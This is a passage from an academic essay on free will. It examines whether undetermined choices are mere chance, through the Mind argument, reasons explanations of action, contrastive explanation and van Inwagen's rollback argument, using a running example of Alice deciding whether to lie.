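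She also questioned what Ayer meant by "accident". We say that someone broke a vase by accident if they didn't mean to, and that someone picked a card by chance if they had no reason to prefer it to the others. Neither remark has anything to do with determinism. Alice meant to lie and had a reason to, so her lie was not an accident in the ordinary sense, whether or not the past fixed it. Hobart's example of the legs has a similar weakness. It is alarming because the legs carry the man off against his wishes, but an undetermined action need not be against anyone's wishes.

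Elizabeth Anscombe (1971), in *Causality and Determination*, attacked the idea behind premise 1. She argued that an effect comes from its cause, but that this does not imply it had to come. We can know that a child caught measles from a brother without supposing that everyone exposed in the same way would catch it. Another of her examples, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter so that it explodes if the counter reaches a certain reading. Some radioactive material lies nearby, and it is undetermined whether it will produce that reading. If the bomb does go off, nobody will doubt that the material caused the explosion.

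In effect, Anscombe took up Hume's offer. If she is right, premise 1 is false, because Alice's reasons could cause her lie without determining it. Compatibilists could then no longer say that an undetermined choice must come from nowhere, like the demon's suggestion. But Anscombe's reply leaves the question of control unanswered. The material caused the bomb to explode, yet nothing and nobody controlled whether it went off. Similarly, Alice had reasons on both sides, and whichever she acted on would have caused her choice. Critics who press the luck objection ask what made her act on one side's reasons rather than the other's.

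### The *Mind* argument

Van Inwagen called this family of arguments the *Mind* argument because so many examples, including Hobart's article and Smart's, had appeared in the philosophical journal *Mind*. Speaks (2009) explains in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories* that the arguments share the claim that putting indeterminism at key places on the way to an action undermines free will instead of making room for it.

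Van Inwagen distinguished three strands of this argument. In the first, critics argue that an undetermined act happens at random, so it isn't really anyone's act. This is Hobart's objection, and Anscombe's account of causation answers much of it. In the second, critics grant that the agent's reasons cause the act, but object that if the reasons don't determine the act, which act they cause is a matter of chance. The rollback argument belongs to this strand.

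The third strand is more technical, and it is awkward for libertarians because it borrows a principle from their own side. Let $Np$ mean that $p$ is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. Van Inwagen proposed a rule that he called Beta:

$$Np,\quad N(p \rightarrow q)\quad \text{therefore}\quad Nq$$

For example, suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether everyone will die if it does. Then nobody has a choice about whether everyone will die.

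Beta supports the incompatibilists' Consequence Argument. Let $P$ describe the remote past, $L$ the laws of nature and $A$ Alice's lie. If determinism is true, $P$ and $L$ together make $A$ inevitable, and nobody has a choice about that connection:

$$N(P \rightarrow (L \rightarrow A))$$

Nobody has a choice about the past, so Beta gives $N(L \rightarrow A)$. Nobody has a choice about the laws either, so a second use of Beta gives $NA$, which means that Alice had no choice about lying.

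Now suppose that Alice's lie was undetermined, and let $D$ describe the desires and beliefs that caused it. By the time she chooses, it is too late to do anything about them, so $ND$. If what they lead to is a matter of chance, nobody has a choice about that either, so $N(D \rightarrow A)$. $NA$ again follows by Beta. An incompatibilist who relies on Beta to show that determinism takes away Alice's choice seems to have to admit that indeterminism does too.

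In *The Mind Argument and Libertarianism* (1998), Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield tried to separate the two arguments. They began with Thomas McKay and David Johnson's counterexample to Beta. Alice could toss a coin but doesn't. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made sure it landed heads. The same is true of tails. But Alice had a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. If we assume that nobody has a choice about necessary truths, Beta implies that she had no such choice, so Beta is invalid.

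Finch and Warfield replaced it with a stricter rule, in which the connection between $p$ and $q$ has to be necessary (written $\Box$):

$$Np,\quad \Box(p \rightarrow q)\quad \text{therefore}\quad Nq$$

The Consequence Argument still works after the change. If determinism is true and nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, it still follows that nobody has a choice about Alice's lie. The third strand fails as it stands, because Alice's desires and beliefs do not necessitate her lie. Libertarians could therefore accept the Consequence Argument and reject the third strand.

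Dana Nelkin (2001), in *The Consequence Argument and the Mind Argument*, replied that the third strand can be repaired. The repaired version uses a single premise, that nobody has a choice about this combined fact: Alice has certain desires and beliefs, and if she has them, she lies. That fact necessitates her lie, so the stricter rule applies. Finch and Warfield had combined the past and the laws in much the same way.

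Nelkin's reply means that libertarians have to reject a premise of the argument, because they can't answer it by disputing its logic alone. They can reject the premise that nobody has a choice about whether Alice's reasons lead to a lie or to the truth. Libertarians think that Alice settles this, and that settling it is what choosing consists in. Anyone who asserts the premise has assumed that an undetermined choice is not up to her, which is what the argument was meant to prove. The third strand therefore depends on the second, where the critic at least tries to show that the outcome is a matter of chance in a sense that excludes control.

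### Compatibilism with and without determinism

If indeterminism doesn't give people control, compatibilists have to explain what does. Ayer contrasts freedom with constraint, and compares an ordinary thief with a kleptomaniac. The thief decides whether to steal, and if he resolved not to, he wouldn't. The kleptomaniac may also deliberate, but he would steal no matter what he resolved. Both thefts have causes, but only the ordinary thief's deliberation affects what he does.

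Later compatibilists developed this into the idea that a free action comes from the agent's own reasons and responds to them. Alice lies to her friend because she thinks the truth will hurt. If she had learned that her friend already knew the truth, she would have had no reason to lie and would have been honest. Neither the demon's victim nor the man with the tic can change what happens in response to a reason.

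Hobart answers the objection that causes bind the thief just as tightly as the kleptomaniac by comparing causes to ligaments, which bind the body's bones together and without which nobody could move. Alice likewise needs the causal links between her concerns, her reasons and her choice to do what she wants, so they do not hold her captive.

Compatibilists have to object that chance weakens the connection between people's reasons and what they do. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, describe a different argument, which hard determinists give in response to quantum physics. Hard determinists think that determinism is true and that nobody is free. They argue that if free will requires control, we lack it whether the laws of nature are deterministic or random, because we don't control the laws in either case. A compatibilist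 can't use this argument against random laws, because it would count equally against deterministic ones.

It is not obvious that control of this kind requires determinism, because a thief whose resolution not to steal had a 99 per cent chance of succeeding would still differ from a kleptomaniac whose resolution had none. Compatibilists disagree about whether it does. Hobart thinks that free will requires our choices to be determined and that every undetermined element reduces it. Hume thinks that morality would collapse without necessity, though he uses "necessity" to mean a regular connection, not an irresistible force.

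Many compatibilists today take no position on whether determinism is true, but are confident that people have free will. Penelope Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, asks whether these attitudes are consistent. Together they commit compatibilists to the view that free will could exist whether determinism is true or false. If chance always removes control, that view is wrong, and a discovery in physics could show that nobody is free. Compatibilists have often considered this kind of dependence on physics a weakness of libertarianism.

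If chance does not always remove control, these compatibilists need an answer to the *Mind* argument. Libertarians can try to use the same answer, but they may not be able to use all of it. A compatibilist can say that a little indeterminism does no harm because the agent's reasons still largely govern the choice. For many libertarians, though, the indeterminism must occur at the moment of choice, when the reasons on each side are strong and the agent could choose either option, which makes chance harder to dismiss as a minor disturbance.

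Hobart's examples do show that indeterminism is not enough for freedom. If a man's legs carried him off against his will, he would not be free just because nothing had determined them to do it. Libertarians can consistently accept this. Anscombe thought that freedom requires physical indeterminism, but also that it requires more than that. A free agent must at least be able to act according to an idea, and an atom whose decay is undetermined can't do that.

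## What do reasons explain about a choice that chance cannot?

Suppose this time Alice tells her friend the truth. If somebody asks why, she can say she had promised to be honest. If a radioactive atom decays between 3.00 and 3.01 and somebody asks why, a physicist can say little more than how likely it was to decay in that minute. Nothing earlier determined either event, yet Alice's answer seems to explain something that the physicist's doesn't. If so, her choice is more than a random event in at least one respect. But Alice also had a reason to lie, and she could have given that reason just as readily if she had lied.

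### Explaining a chance event

If an atom with a half-life of one hour is still intact at 3.00, the probability that it will decay within the next minute is $1 - 2^{-1/60}$, or about 1.1 per cent. Philosophers of science have disagreed about whether such a low probability can explain the decay.

Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), thought an explanation should show that the event was to be expected, so a probability can explain an event only if it is high. We could then explain why the atom decayed within ten hours, which had a probability of 99.9 per cent, but not why it decayed in that first minute. We also could not explain why about one atom in a thousand lasts longer than ten hours, although the same theory predicts this.

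In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), Peter Railton dropped the requirement that an explanation show the event was highly probable. On his account, we explain a radioactive decay by deriving its probability from a theory of the nucleus and adding that the decay occurred. This identifies the kind of process that produced the decay, whether or not it was likely. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and chance events have causal histories too.

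Railton and Lewis have the better view, but even on their accounts we cannot explain why the atom decayed in this minute rather than the next, because everything that was true of it before 3.00 would also have been true if it had decayed later. Lewis concluded that we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why the process had that outcome rather than another.

### What Alice saw in telling the truth

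*Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the first paper in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives the best-known account of how reasons explain actions. For Davidson, a reason explains an action only if it lets us see something that the agent saw, or thought she saw, in doing it. The reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Alice wants to keep her promises and believes that telling the truth will keep one. The attitude need not be a considered judgement. Davidson imagines a man who wants all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it would be worth doing.

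A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. When Davidson flips a switch because he wants light, he also unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. These are the same action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. Chances are less limited in what they explain. If an atom's decay sets off an alarm, the probability of the decay also helps to explain the alarm.

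Because a reason includes an aim and a belief, we can also ask whether the action made sense. If Alice tells the truth because she wrongly remembers promising to, her belief still explains her action, but she has made a mistake, which an atom cannot do when it decays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that really favour an action from those that the agent believes favour it and acts on.

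In *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, Anton (2025) shows when a reason explains a choice, using the example of Gwen, who takes her uncle off life support. In one version, he had asked to stay on it and she wants his money, so her reason explains what she does without justifying it. In another, he is secretly rich and has left her everything, but she doesn't know this, so the inheritance can't explain her decision, even if it looks like a motive.

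### The reason one has and the reason one acts on

A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. In Davidson's example, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain but also wants him out of the way. Both motives favour the poisoning, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one he acted on. So we cannot find out why he did it just by listing his reasons. Davidson argues that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to act.

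In 1963 many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for changing their minds. One obstacle was that causes seem to require laws, and there is no strict law about what people do when they have promised to be honest. Davidson replied that we can be sure a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. A law must cover the case, but it may use quite different concepts from the ones we use to describe it. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's *Tribune*, no law of nature will be about newspapers. Similarly, when someone acts honestly because of a promise, the laws behind the action might be about neurons and not about promises.

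Libertarians can use Davidson's solution if, as Anscombe argued, a cause need not guarantee its effect. Davidson, however, listed Anscombe among the philosophers who had given up the causal view of reasons.

However, a reason can cause a movement without the person acting for that reason. In *Freedom to Act*, a later essay in the same collection, Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that is.

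### Reasons that explain without causing

Carl Ginet thinks that reasons can explain an action without causing it. His chapter *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990) answers an argument against incompatibilism. According to this argument, free actions need not be undetermined, because people do them for reasons and only determined events can be explained by reasons. Ginet rejects the second premise and offers an account of these explanations that does not rely on laws of nature.

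The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* adapts one of his examples. A woman has left her glasses in a room where a friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses. She would also like his company, so part of her wants to wake him, though she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in, believing that this will help with both. For Ginet, she goes in to get her glasses if

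(a) she already wanted to get them, and

(b) as she goes in, she remembers this desire and intends her going in to help satisfy it.

If she has no such intention about her desire to wake him, that desire is not her reason for going in. For Ginet, what she intends at the time determines which of her reasons she acts on, regardless of what caused her to move.

But suppose only the desire for company, and not the desire for her glasses, causes her to go through the door. Alfred Mele and other defenders of the causal view would deny that she is acting to get her glasses. Even Hugh McCann, who rejects the causal view as Ginet does, points out that someone can have an intention of this kind and fail to carry it out. Ginet also makes her intention partly about her own desire, when she may be thinking only of the glasses. And since she can have a reason for forming the intention, Ginet seems to need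 a second intention to explain the first, and so on without end.

The objection about the idle desire is the most serious. We often suspect that people were moved by something other than the respectable motive they sincerely give, and Ginet's account makes that suspicion hard to state. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, describes this as Davidson's challenge to every non-causal account, which must connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does and not only with what she ought to do.

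Davidson's view is therefore easier to defend, but neither view requires Alice's reasons to have made her action inevitable.

### An illustration with an umbrella

An action can follow a reason closely without being certain. In an invented example, a woman checks the weather forecast every morning. She takes an umbrella with probability 0.95 if the forecast is rain and 0.05 if it is dry. The two forecasts are equally likely, so she takes the umbrella on about half of many mornings. Someone who recorded only whether she took it would find 1 bit of entropy per morning, the same as for a fair coin toss.

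Once we know the forecast, much less uncertainty is left:

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing the forecast removes the other 0.71 bits of uncertainty about her action. Information theorists call this reduction the mutual information between the forecast and the action, because knowing the action would reduce uncertainty about the forecast by the same amount. If she tossed a fair coin instead, knowing the forecast would leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information would be zero.

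Two series of choices can have the same entropy, Georgiev's measure of free will, even if one follows the agent's reasons and the other ignores them.

But mutual information does not measure free will either. If she took the umbrella on 5 per cent of the rainy mornings and 95 per cent of the dry ones, the figure would still be 0.71 bits, although she would be behaving absurdly. The figure is also the same in both directions, yet her umbrella does not explain the forecast. And it does not show that she acts on the forecast. She may never read it, while her husband does and leaves the umbrella by the door when he expects rain.

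A thermostat does better than the woman. If it turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold and off otherwise, and each happens half the time, its output has 1 bit of entropy, all of it shared with the temperature. It still fails List's test for free will. Sensitivity to an input may be necessary for acting on reasons, but it isn't enough for free will.

### Why the truth rather than a lie?

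The woman's choice is easy to explain because the rainy forecast gives her a good reason to take the umbrella, and she has little reason to leave it. Alice has good reasons both to tell the truth and to lie. Suppose she had a 50% chance of doing each. Her promise can explain why she told the truth, and her wish to spare her friend could have explained a lie, but it is not clear that either can explain why she told the truth *rather than* lied. An explanation of why someone did one thing rather than another is called a contrastive explanation.

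Some critics of libertarianism think that an agent controls her choice only if something explains why she made it rather than another. *The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein, 2018) quotes Michael Almeida and Mark Bernstein, who complain that an explanation compatible with the opposite choice leaves us not knowing why the agent made this one instead. Ishtiyaque Haji imagines that Jones and a counterpart with exactly the same past choose differently, and argues that the difference is luck unless prior reasons or motives account for it.

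Haji adds that this explanation need not be deterministic. Elzein observes that this concession doesn't help most libertarians. If Alice's choice is open until she makes it, another Alice with exactly the same past, and therefore the same prior reasons, could lie instead.

Peter Lipton's Difference Condition supports the critics. Lipton says that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first and the absence of a corresponding event that would have favoured the second. Almeida and Bernstein apply this to job offers. If only one university offers me a job, the offer explains why I go there rather than elsewhere, but if two make equally attractive offers, neither offer explains why I chose one over the other. Alice's choice is like the second case, because her wish to spare her friend corresponds to her promise.

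Randolph Clarke took the opposite side in *Contrastive Rational Explanation of Free Choice* (1996), arguing that reasons can explain why someone made one undetermined choice rather than another. This is most plausible when the reasons are unequal. If Alice considers honesty more important and tells the truth, her ranking helps explain why she didn't lie, even if she might have. But if she lies, her ranking only makes the lie more puzzling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some libertarians go further and claim that there is a contrastive explanation whichever choice she makes. They think it is enough that the reasons for the choice she made raised its probability and caused it.

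Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, defends this claim more generally. Most philosophers of science now accept that we can explain an undetermined event, but some still deny that we can explain why it happened rather than something else. Hitchcock calls this an untenable compromise. He proposes, roughly, that we take it as given that one of the two outcomes happened, then ask what affected the probability that it was this one. The rainy forecast raised the probability of taking the umbrella from 0.5 to 0.95, so it explains why the woman took it rather than left it. Similarly, suppose that without her promise Alice would have told the truth with a probability of 0.1. The promise raised this to 0.5, so it helps to explain why she told the truth rather than lied.

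Elliott Sober proposes a stricter limit, that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. On this view, if Alice was equally likely to lie or tell the truth, those probabilities could not explain why she did one rather than the other. If she had a 0.3 probability of telling the truth, they could explain only why she lied.

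The two proposals suit people who know different things. Hearing about the promise helps a friend who has always found Alice tactful and asks what made her honest this time, but not someone who already knows about the promise and her wish to be kind. Elzein reports that Hitchcock makes a similar point about explanations in general, that their adequacy may depend more on what the listener already knows than on whether the causes were deterministic. Haji's question, though, comes from someone who knows everything about Alice's past. Both Alices made the promise, so telling this person that it made honesty more likely for both won't explain why only one was honest.

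Pruss (2011), in *Contrastive explanations of free choices*, tries to answer even this questioner. Pruss thinks it is enough to find a fact that explains why Alice told the truth rather than lied, and that could not have explained a lie. The fact Pruss suggests is that her reasons favoured the truth with *at least* a certain strength and lying with *at most* a certain strength.

This is ingenious but too easy. Suppose we could measure the strength of reasons, and Alice's promise and her wish to be kind each had a strength of 6. Then her reasons favoured the truth with a strength of at least 6 and lying with at most 6. But they also favoured lying with a strength of at least 6 and the truth with at most 6. Both statements were true before she chose, and by Pruss's method we would pick whichever one fitted her choice.

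### Would determinism supply the missing explanation?

If nobody can give the all-knowing questioner a contrastive explanation of Alice's choice, critics conclude that she lacks something because of indeterminism. Elzein replies that determinism would not provide it either. If someone tampered with a woman's brain and forced her to choose one option, we could explain why she chose it rather than the other, but she would have no control. So the explanation the critics need must mention the agent's own reasons, motives or character. When the reasons on each side are about equally strong, those factors often don't settle which option the agent chooses, even if physics is deterministic.

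Computers often use a pseudorandom generator to choose between conflicting instructions. If a deterministic brain does something similar, a neuroscientist with perfect knowledge could explain why Alice told the truth instead of lying, but the explanation might be tiny differences at her synapses that have nothing to do with honesty or kindness.

Even a psychological explanation of a choice may add nothing to the chooser's control over it. In one of Elzein's examples, Natalia has to choose between two equally good candidates for a job. She picks the one in a blue shirt because she happened to see something pleasing of that colour earlier that day. This explains why she picked that candidate rather than the other, but it is hard to believe that she would have had less control without that influence.

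Critics could insist on a contrastive explanation and accept that nobody is responsible for a difficult choice, whether or not determinism is true. Few compatibilists would want to say this. Elzein's argument doesn't show that Alice controls an undetermined choice, but it makes the lack of a contrastive explanation a poor reason to prefer a determined one.

Anton thinks it is a mistake to demand a reason for a reason. Alice's promise was what Anton calls an "enough-reason", one she could act on as things stood but that did not guarantee she would. If we know she acted on it, we know why she told the truth, though there may be no answer to the further question of why she acted on that reason. The same is true when we explain why a bridge collapsed. Cracks, heavy traffic and warm weather may explain why it fell today and not last week, but we could ask about endless other contrasts, and we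 stop when we are satisfied.

The question might also have an answer that is not a reason. *Beyond Rationalism* considers the view that when an agent's reasons don't single out one option as best, some further psychological force or tendency leads her to choose one. This might satisfy our curiosity, but it would not reassure a libertarian, who wants Alice herself to settle the matter rather than a tendency.

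Anton is right that explanations by reasons have to end somewhere, since otherwise nobody could act for a reason, even in a deterministic world. But where they end matters. Alice's promise explains why she told the truth, which no probability could do, and it makes her action intelligible to her and her friend. Yet nothing in her past explains why she acted on the promise rather than on her wish to be kind, just as nothing in the atom's past explains why it decayed in that minute rather than the next.

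Libertarians can say that this is where Alice makes the choice. Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian, doubts that free agency requires contrastive explanations. Shabo grants that it might not, but denies that acting on one of two sets of reasons makes it up to Alice which set prevails. He suspects that doubts about undetermined choices may lead people to demand a contrastive explanation as much as the demand leads them to doubt. Anyone who already doubts that the choice was up to Alice will look for something in her past that made the difference, and may still doubt it after giving up the search.

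## Would replaying the same moment show that an undetermined choice is chance?

Van Inwagen tried to show that such doubts are justified with the rollback argument. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), he imagines that Alice freely tells the truth when she could have lied. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute earlier, so that Alice has the same memories and reasons as before, and lets events go forward again. If her choice is undetermined, she may lie this time. God repeats this a thousand times while we watch.

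Van Inwagen supposes that Alice tells the truth in about half of the replays. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, an article on the website Peped, quotes his figures. Counting her original choice, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand. He thinks anyone who had watched 726 replays would have the "inescapable impression" that whatever happened in the 727th would be due to chance. The 727th replay is just like the others, and they are all just like the original. So if what Alice does in the replays is a matter of chance, her original choice was too, whether or not God ever replays anything.

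The philosopher Christopher Franklin objects that one world can't have two futures, so if God really turned back time, Alice would do the same thing again. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, answer that God could instead wait until Alice had chosen, erase her memory of choosing, put every particle back where it was and let her choose again.

Buchak (2013), in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument in three premises:

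(P1) If Alice's choice is undetermined, the more often God replays it, the more likely the ratio of lies to truths is to converge on a definite number.

(P2) If the ratio would converge, then just before Alice chose, lying and telling the truth each had a definite objective probability.

(P3) If an act has a definite objective probability at a certain time, it is not free at that time.

It follows that an undetermined choice is never free. Most critics had attacked P3. Buchak attacks P1, which almost everyone had taken for granted.

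### Why would the ratio settle down?

Suppose Alice lies 35 times in the first 100 replays, 326 times in the first 1,000 and 3,076 times in the first 10,000. We would be fairly confident that the share of lies was settling at about 30 per cent. The best explanation would be that she had a 0.3 probability of lying each time, which is why Buchak accepts P2. But the share may not have to settle anywhere. Van Inwagen says it almost certainly will, and Buchak thinks he must be relying on the law of large numbers.

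This law applies to repeated, independent trials in which an outcome has the same probability $p$ every time. If the outcome occurs $S_n$ times in $n$ trials, then for any margin $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small,

$$P\left(\left|\frac{S_n}{n} - p\right| > \varepsilon\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

As the number of trials grows, the share with that outcome becomes increasingly likely to be close to $p$. With a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads falls outside 45 to 55 per cent is about 27 per cent after 100 tosses, 0.14 per cent after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000.

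We can apply the law to a coin because we assume the coin has a definite probability of landing heads. To apply it to Alice, we would have to assume she has a definite probability of lying, which is what P1 and P2 were supposed to establish. Buchak concludes that the argument begs the question.

Without that assumption, Alice might lie the first time, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90, tell the truth the next 900, and so on.

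| Replays so far | Latest run of choices | Lies so far | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lie | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 truths | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 lies | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 truths | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 lies | 9,091 | 90.91% |

However long this continues, the share keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11 and never settles.

The series looks contrived, especially since every replay starts from the same state and nothing in that state could record the earlier ones. But van Inwagen needs it to be improbable, not just odd, and if Alice's choices have no probabilities, nothing in the story makes one series more probable than another. Similarly, if God kept putting Norton's ball back on top of its dome, Newton's laws would not determine how often it would start to slide within the first minute.

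Libertarians can therefore accept P3 and still believe in free will, as long as they deny that free acts have definite probabilities. Buchak calls people who accept P3 "chance-incompatibilists", and thinks physics may leave room for their view. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if somebody makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that somebody will make it. Buchak admits that this argument is less helpful to anyone who thinks a choice is itself a microscopic event of the kind physicists study, because those events have probabilities once somebody makes a measurement.

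### Can reasons have force without probabilities?

Schlosser (2017), in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts Buchak's criticism of P1 but considers it an "empty victory" for libertarians. If Alice seems to lack control when her probability of telling the truth is exactly 0.5, she seems to lack it just as much when it is roughly 0.5, or merely higher than the probability of lying. The critic therefore only needs each option to have some objective probability before Alice chooses, even if that probability is indefinite and the ratio doesn't converge.

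Schlosser argues that libertarians' own view of free agents commits them to this. A free agent must be able to act rationally, so the reasons that seem stronger to her must tend to have more influence on what she does. Suppose Alice judges that her reasons for honesty far outweigh her reasons for lying. Since her choice is undetermined, those reasons don't guarantee that she will be honest. Schlosser cannot see what their greater influence could be, other than making honesty more likely.

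Schlosser grants that this is not a strict proof, and some philosophers reject this way of arguing. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, had already argued that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation gives us reason to think that our free choices have particular probabilities. This doesn't fully answer Schlosser, whose argument doesn't need particular probabilities. People sometimes infer that undetermined choices have objective probabilities from the fact that we are usually more motivated to take some options than others. Conti (2024), in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, makes the broader objection that one premise of this inference conflicts with a widely accepted principle about how objective probabilities change over time.

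We can't tell from statistics about behaviour whether an undetermined choice is chance, either. The woman with the umbrella takes it on 95 per cent of rainy mornings, but that figure covers many different situations, and her action might not have had a probability in any of them.

Still, libertarians who deny that free choices have probabilities need another explanation for why people behave so regularly. Furlong (2017), in *Libertarianism, the Rollback Argument, and the Objective Probability of Free Choices*, concludes that for most libertarians the disadvantages of denying this outweigh the advantages. Although Buchak has shown that the replays cannot prove that Alice's choice had a probability, most contemporary libertarians seem to accept that free choices have probabilities, so they have to reject P3.

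### Does "chance" change its meaning?

Van Inwagen also gives a simpler version of the argument, using the dilemma's two steps about chance: an undetermined act is a matter of chance, and an act that is a matter of chance is not free. Ekstrom objected in 2003 that no single meaning of "chance" makes both statements true. As Shabo explains, Ekstrom considers several meanings. If "chance" means having had a probability below 1, a chance act can still be free. If it means happening unpredictably and without any intention or purpose, Alice's choice was not a matter of chance.

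Other meanings give the argument no more help:

| "It was a matter of chance" means | Is this true of every undetermined choice? | Would it make the choice unfree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have predicted it | Nobody could have been certain, but a friend might have had good reason to expect it | No, since people can surprise each other by what they freely do |
| Nothing determined it | Yes, by definition | Libertarians say no |
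| The agent did not control it | Libertarians say no | Yes |
| The agent did not intend it | No | Not always, since someone who carelessly knocks over a glass could have been more careful |

None of these meanings gets an uncontroversial "yes" in both columns. Van Inwagen could avoid switching between meanings by using the replays as evidence that the agent does not control an undetermined choice.

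Shabo also argues that to make free will a mystery, van Inwagen needs only the claim that no act with a probability below 1 is in fact free. This is weaker than the claim Ekstrom attributes to him, that no such act could possibly be free, and he can support it with further facts about how undetermined choices come about. Shabo is right that the weaker claim would be enough, but it still needs support. He concedes that the impression the replays make on us does not establish that Alice's choice is like a randomized outcome. He supports the claim mainly with a version of the replays that adds a randomizing device in the brain.

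### What a settled ratio shows about control

Suppose we watched the replays and Alice told the truth about half the time. Franklin thinks this should not trouble any libertarian. Calling her choice undetermined just means that she could have chosen differently given the same past, so of course her choices vary. Shabo defends the rollback argument against Franklin in *Assimilations and Rollbacks* (2014).

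Bernáth and Tőzsér also think Franklin misses the worrying fact, which is that we could expect the choices to approach a certain ratio. They argue that only chance explains this expectation. If somebody tosses a fair coin twice, there are four equally likely patterns: two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, and two tails. One head and one tail is twice as likely as two heads because two of the patterns produce it. But this reasoning works only if the pattern is a matter of chance.

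O'Connor replies that a probability does not settle what the agent does. If he has an objective probability of 0.8 of joining his students at the pub, this measures how strongly he is inclined to go, and we can use it to predict how often he would go over many similar situations. On any particular evening, he can act on the inclination or resist it. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, also argues that choosing differently in different replays need not reduce an agent's control.

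Bernáth and Tőzsér answer that O'Connor cannot consistently accept both the probability and the control. If Alice settles what happens in every replay, she also settles the ratio of outcomes across the replays, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. They conclude that libertarians who want this much control should deny that free choices have objective probabilities, as Buchak suggested.

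This is a serious difficulty for O'Connor, but it may not defeat his view. Alice makes only one choice in each replay and doesn't know about the other replays, so she never decides what the ratio will be. Someone who knew how strongly honesty and kindness each attracted her could expect her to choose honesty in some replays and kindness in others, and that doesn't seem to mean that she wasn't the one choosing. It is less clear why they could expect a precise ratio.

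In the blog post *The replay argument*, Pruss (2022) distinguishes three possible results: the share of each choice settles at some value between 0 and 1, Alice chooses the same way every time, or the share never settles. Pruss argues that the first result is either neutral or counts in favour of the agent's control. If Alice told the truth in all of a thousand replays, we would suspect that something determined her to. If the share swung back and forth as it does in Buchak's series, her behaviour would seem more erratic, not more controlled. Since we could have doubts whatever we saw, a settled ratio can't be strong evidence that she lacks control.

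The replays do make it vivid that nothing about Alice before her choice differs between the times she lies and the times she tells the truth. Shabo thinks this forces us to ask what makes the result up to her. The question is fair, but it arises as soon as we suppose her choice is undetermined, with or without replays. Van Inwagen goes further and claims that the result is not up to her. His claim rests on an impression that many people would probably have after watching a few hundred replays. Libertarians can admit they would share it and still think it mistaken.

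### A ratio that Alice cannot change

*A New Role for Rollbacks* tries to replace the impression with an argument. The paper accepts Buchak's objection, so it supposes that the laws of nature give every possible choice a probability, rather than using the replays to show this. It uses the replays to support P3 instead.

Suppose that Alice has a 0.3 probability of lying in each replay. We can then apply the law of large numbers without begging the question, and in a long enough series of replays the share of lies is practically certain to be close to 30 per cent. Alice seems unable to change this. Compare her with someone who designs a digital picture by freely choosing the colour of every pixel. Because the designer could have chosen each pixel differently, they could have made a very different picture. Likewise, if Alice could choose otherwise in each replay in the way that free will requires,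 she should be able to bring about a very different share of lies. According to the paper, she cannot do this, so she also lacks the ability to choose otherwise in the individual replays.

Randolph Clarke described a case that seems to undermine this reasoning. A person presses either a red or a blue button a hundred times and must finish with 60 red presses and 40 blue. The person can't change the totals but can still choose which button to press each time. According to the paper, an outside requirement sets the totals in Clarke's case, whereas the ratio in the replays comes entirely from the individual choices.

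This version is better than the original because it is not circular. Its weak point is the step from what Alice will almost certainly not do to what she cannot do. The paper defends this step by arguing that we rightly ignore extremely small probabilities, such as the probability that a solid object will disappear and reappear far away. But nobody has the power to make an object do that even once, whereas whether Alice has the power to lie in each replay is what is in dispute.

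Suppose she has made a hundred separate promises and has a 0.01 probability of breaking each one, whatever happens with the others. The probability that she will break them all is $10^{-200}$. We can be sure that she won't, but we can't conclude from this alone that she was unable to break any of them.

The comparison with the designer is also imperfect, because the designer can look at the picture so far and choose the next pixel to suit it. Alice doesn't remember the other replays, so she couldn't aim for a particular share of lies even if every choice were fully up to her.

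The paper's conclusion applies only if every undetermined choice has a probability, so libertarians could avoid it by accepting Buchak's suggestion that free choices have none. But as the paper points out, if Alice lacks control when her choice has a probability, it is hard to see how removing the probability would give her control.

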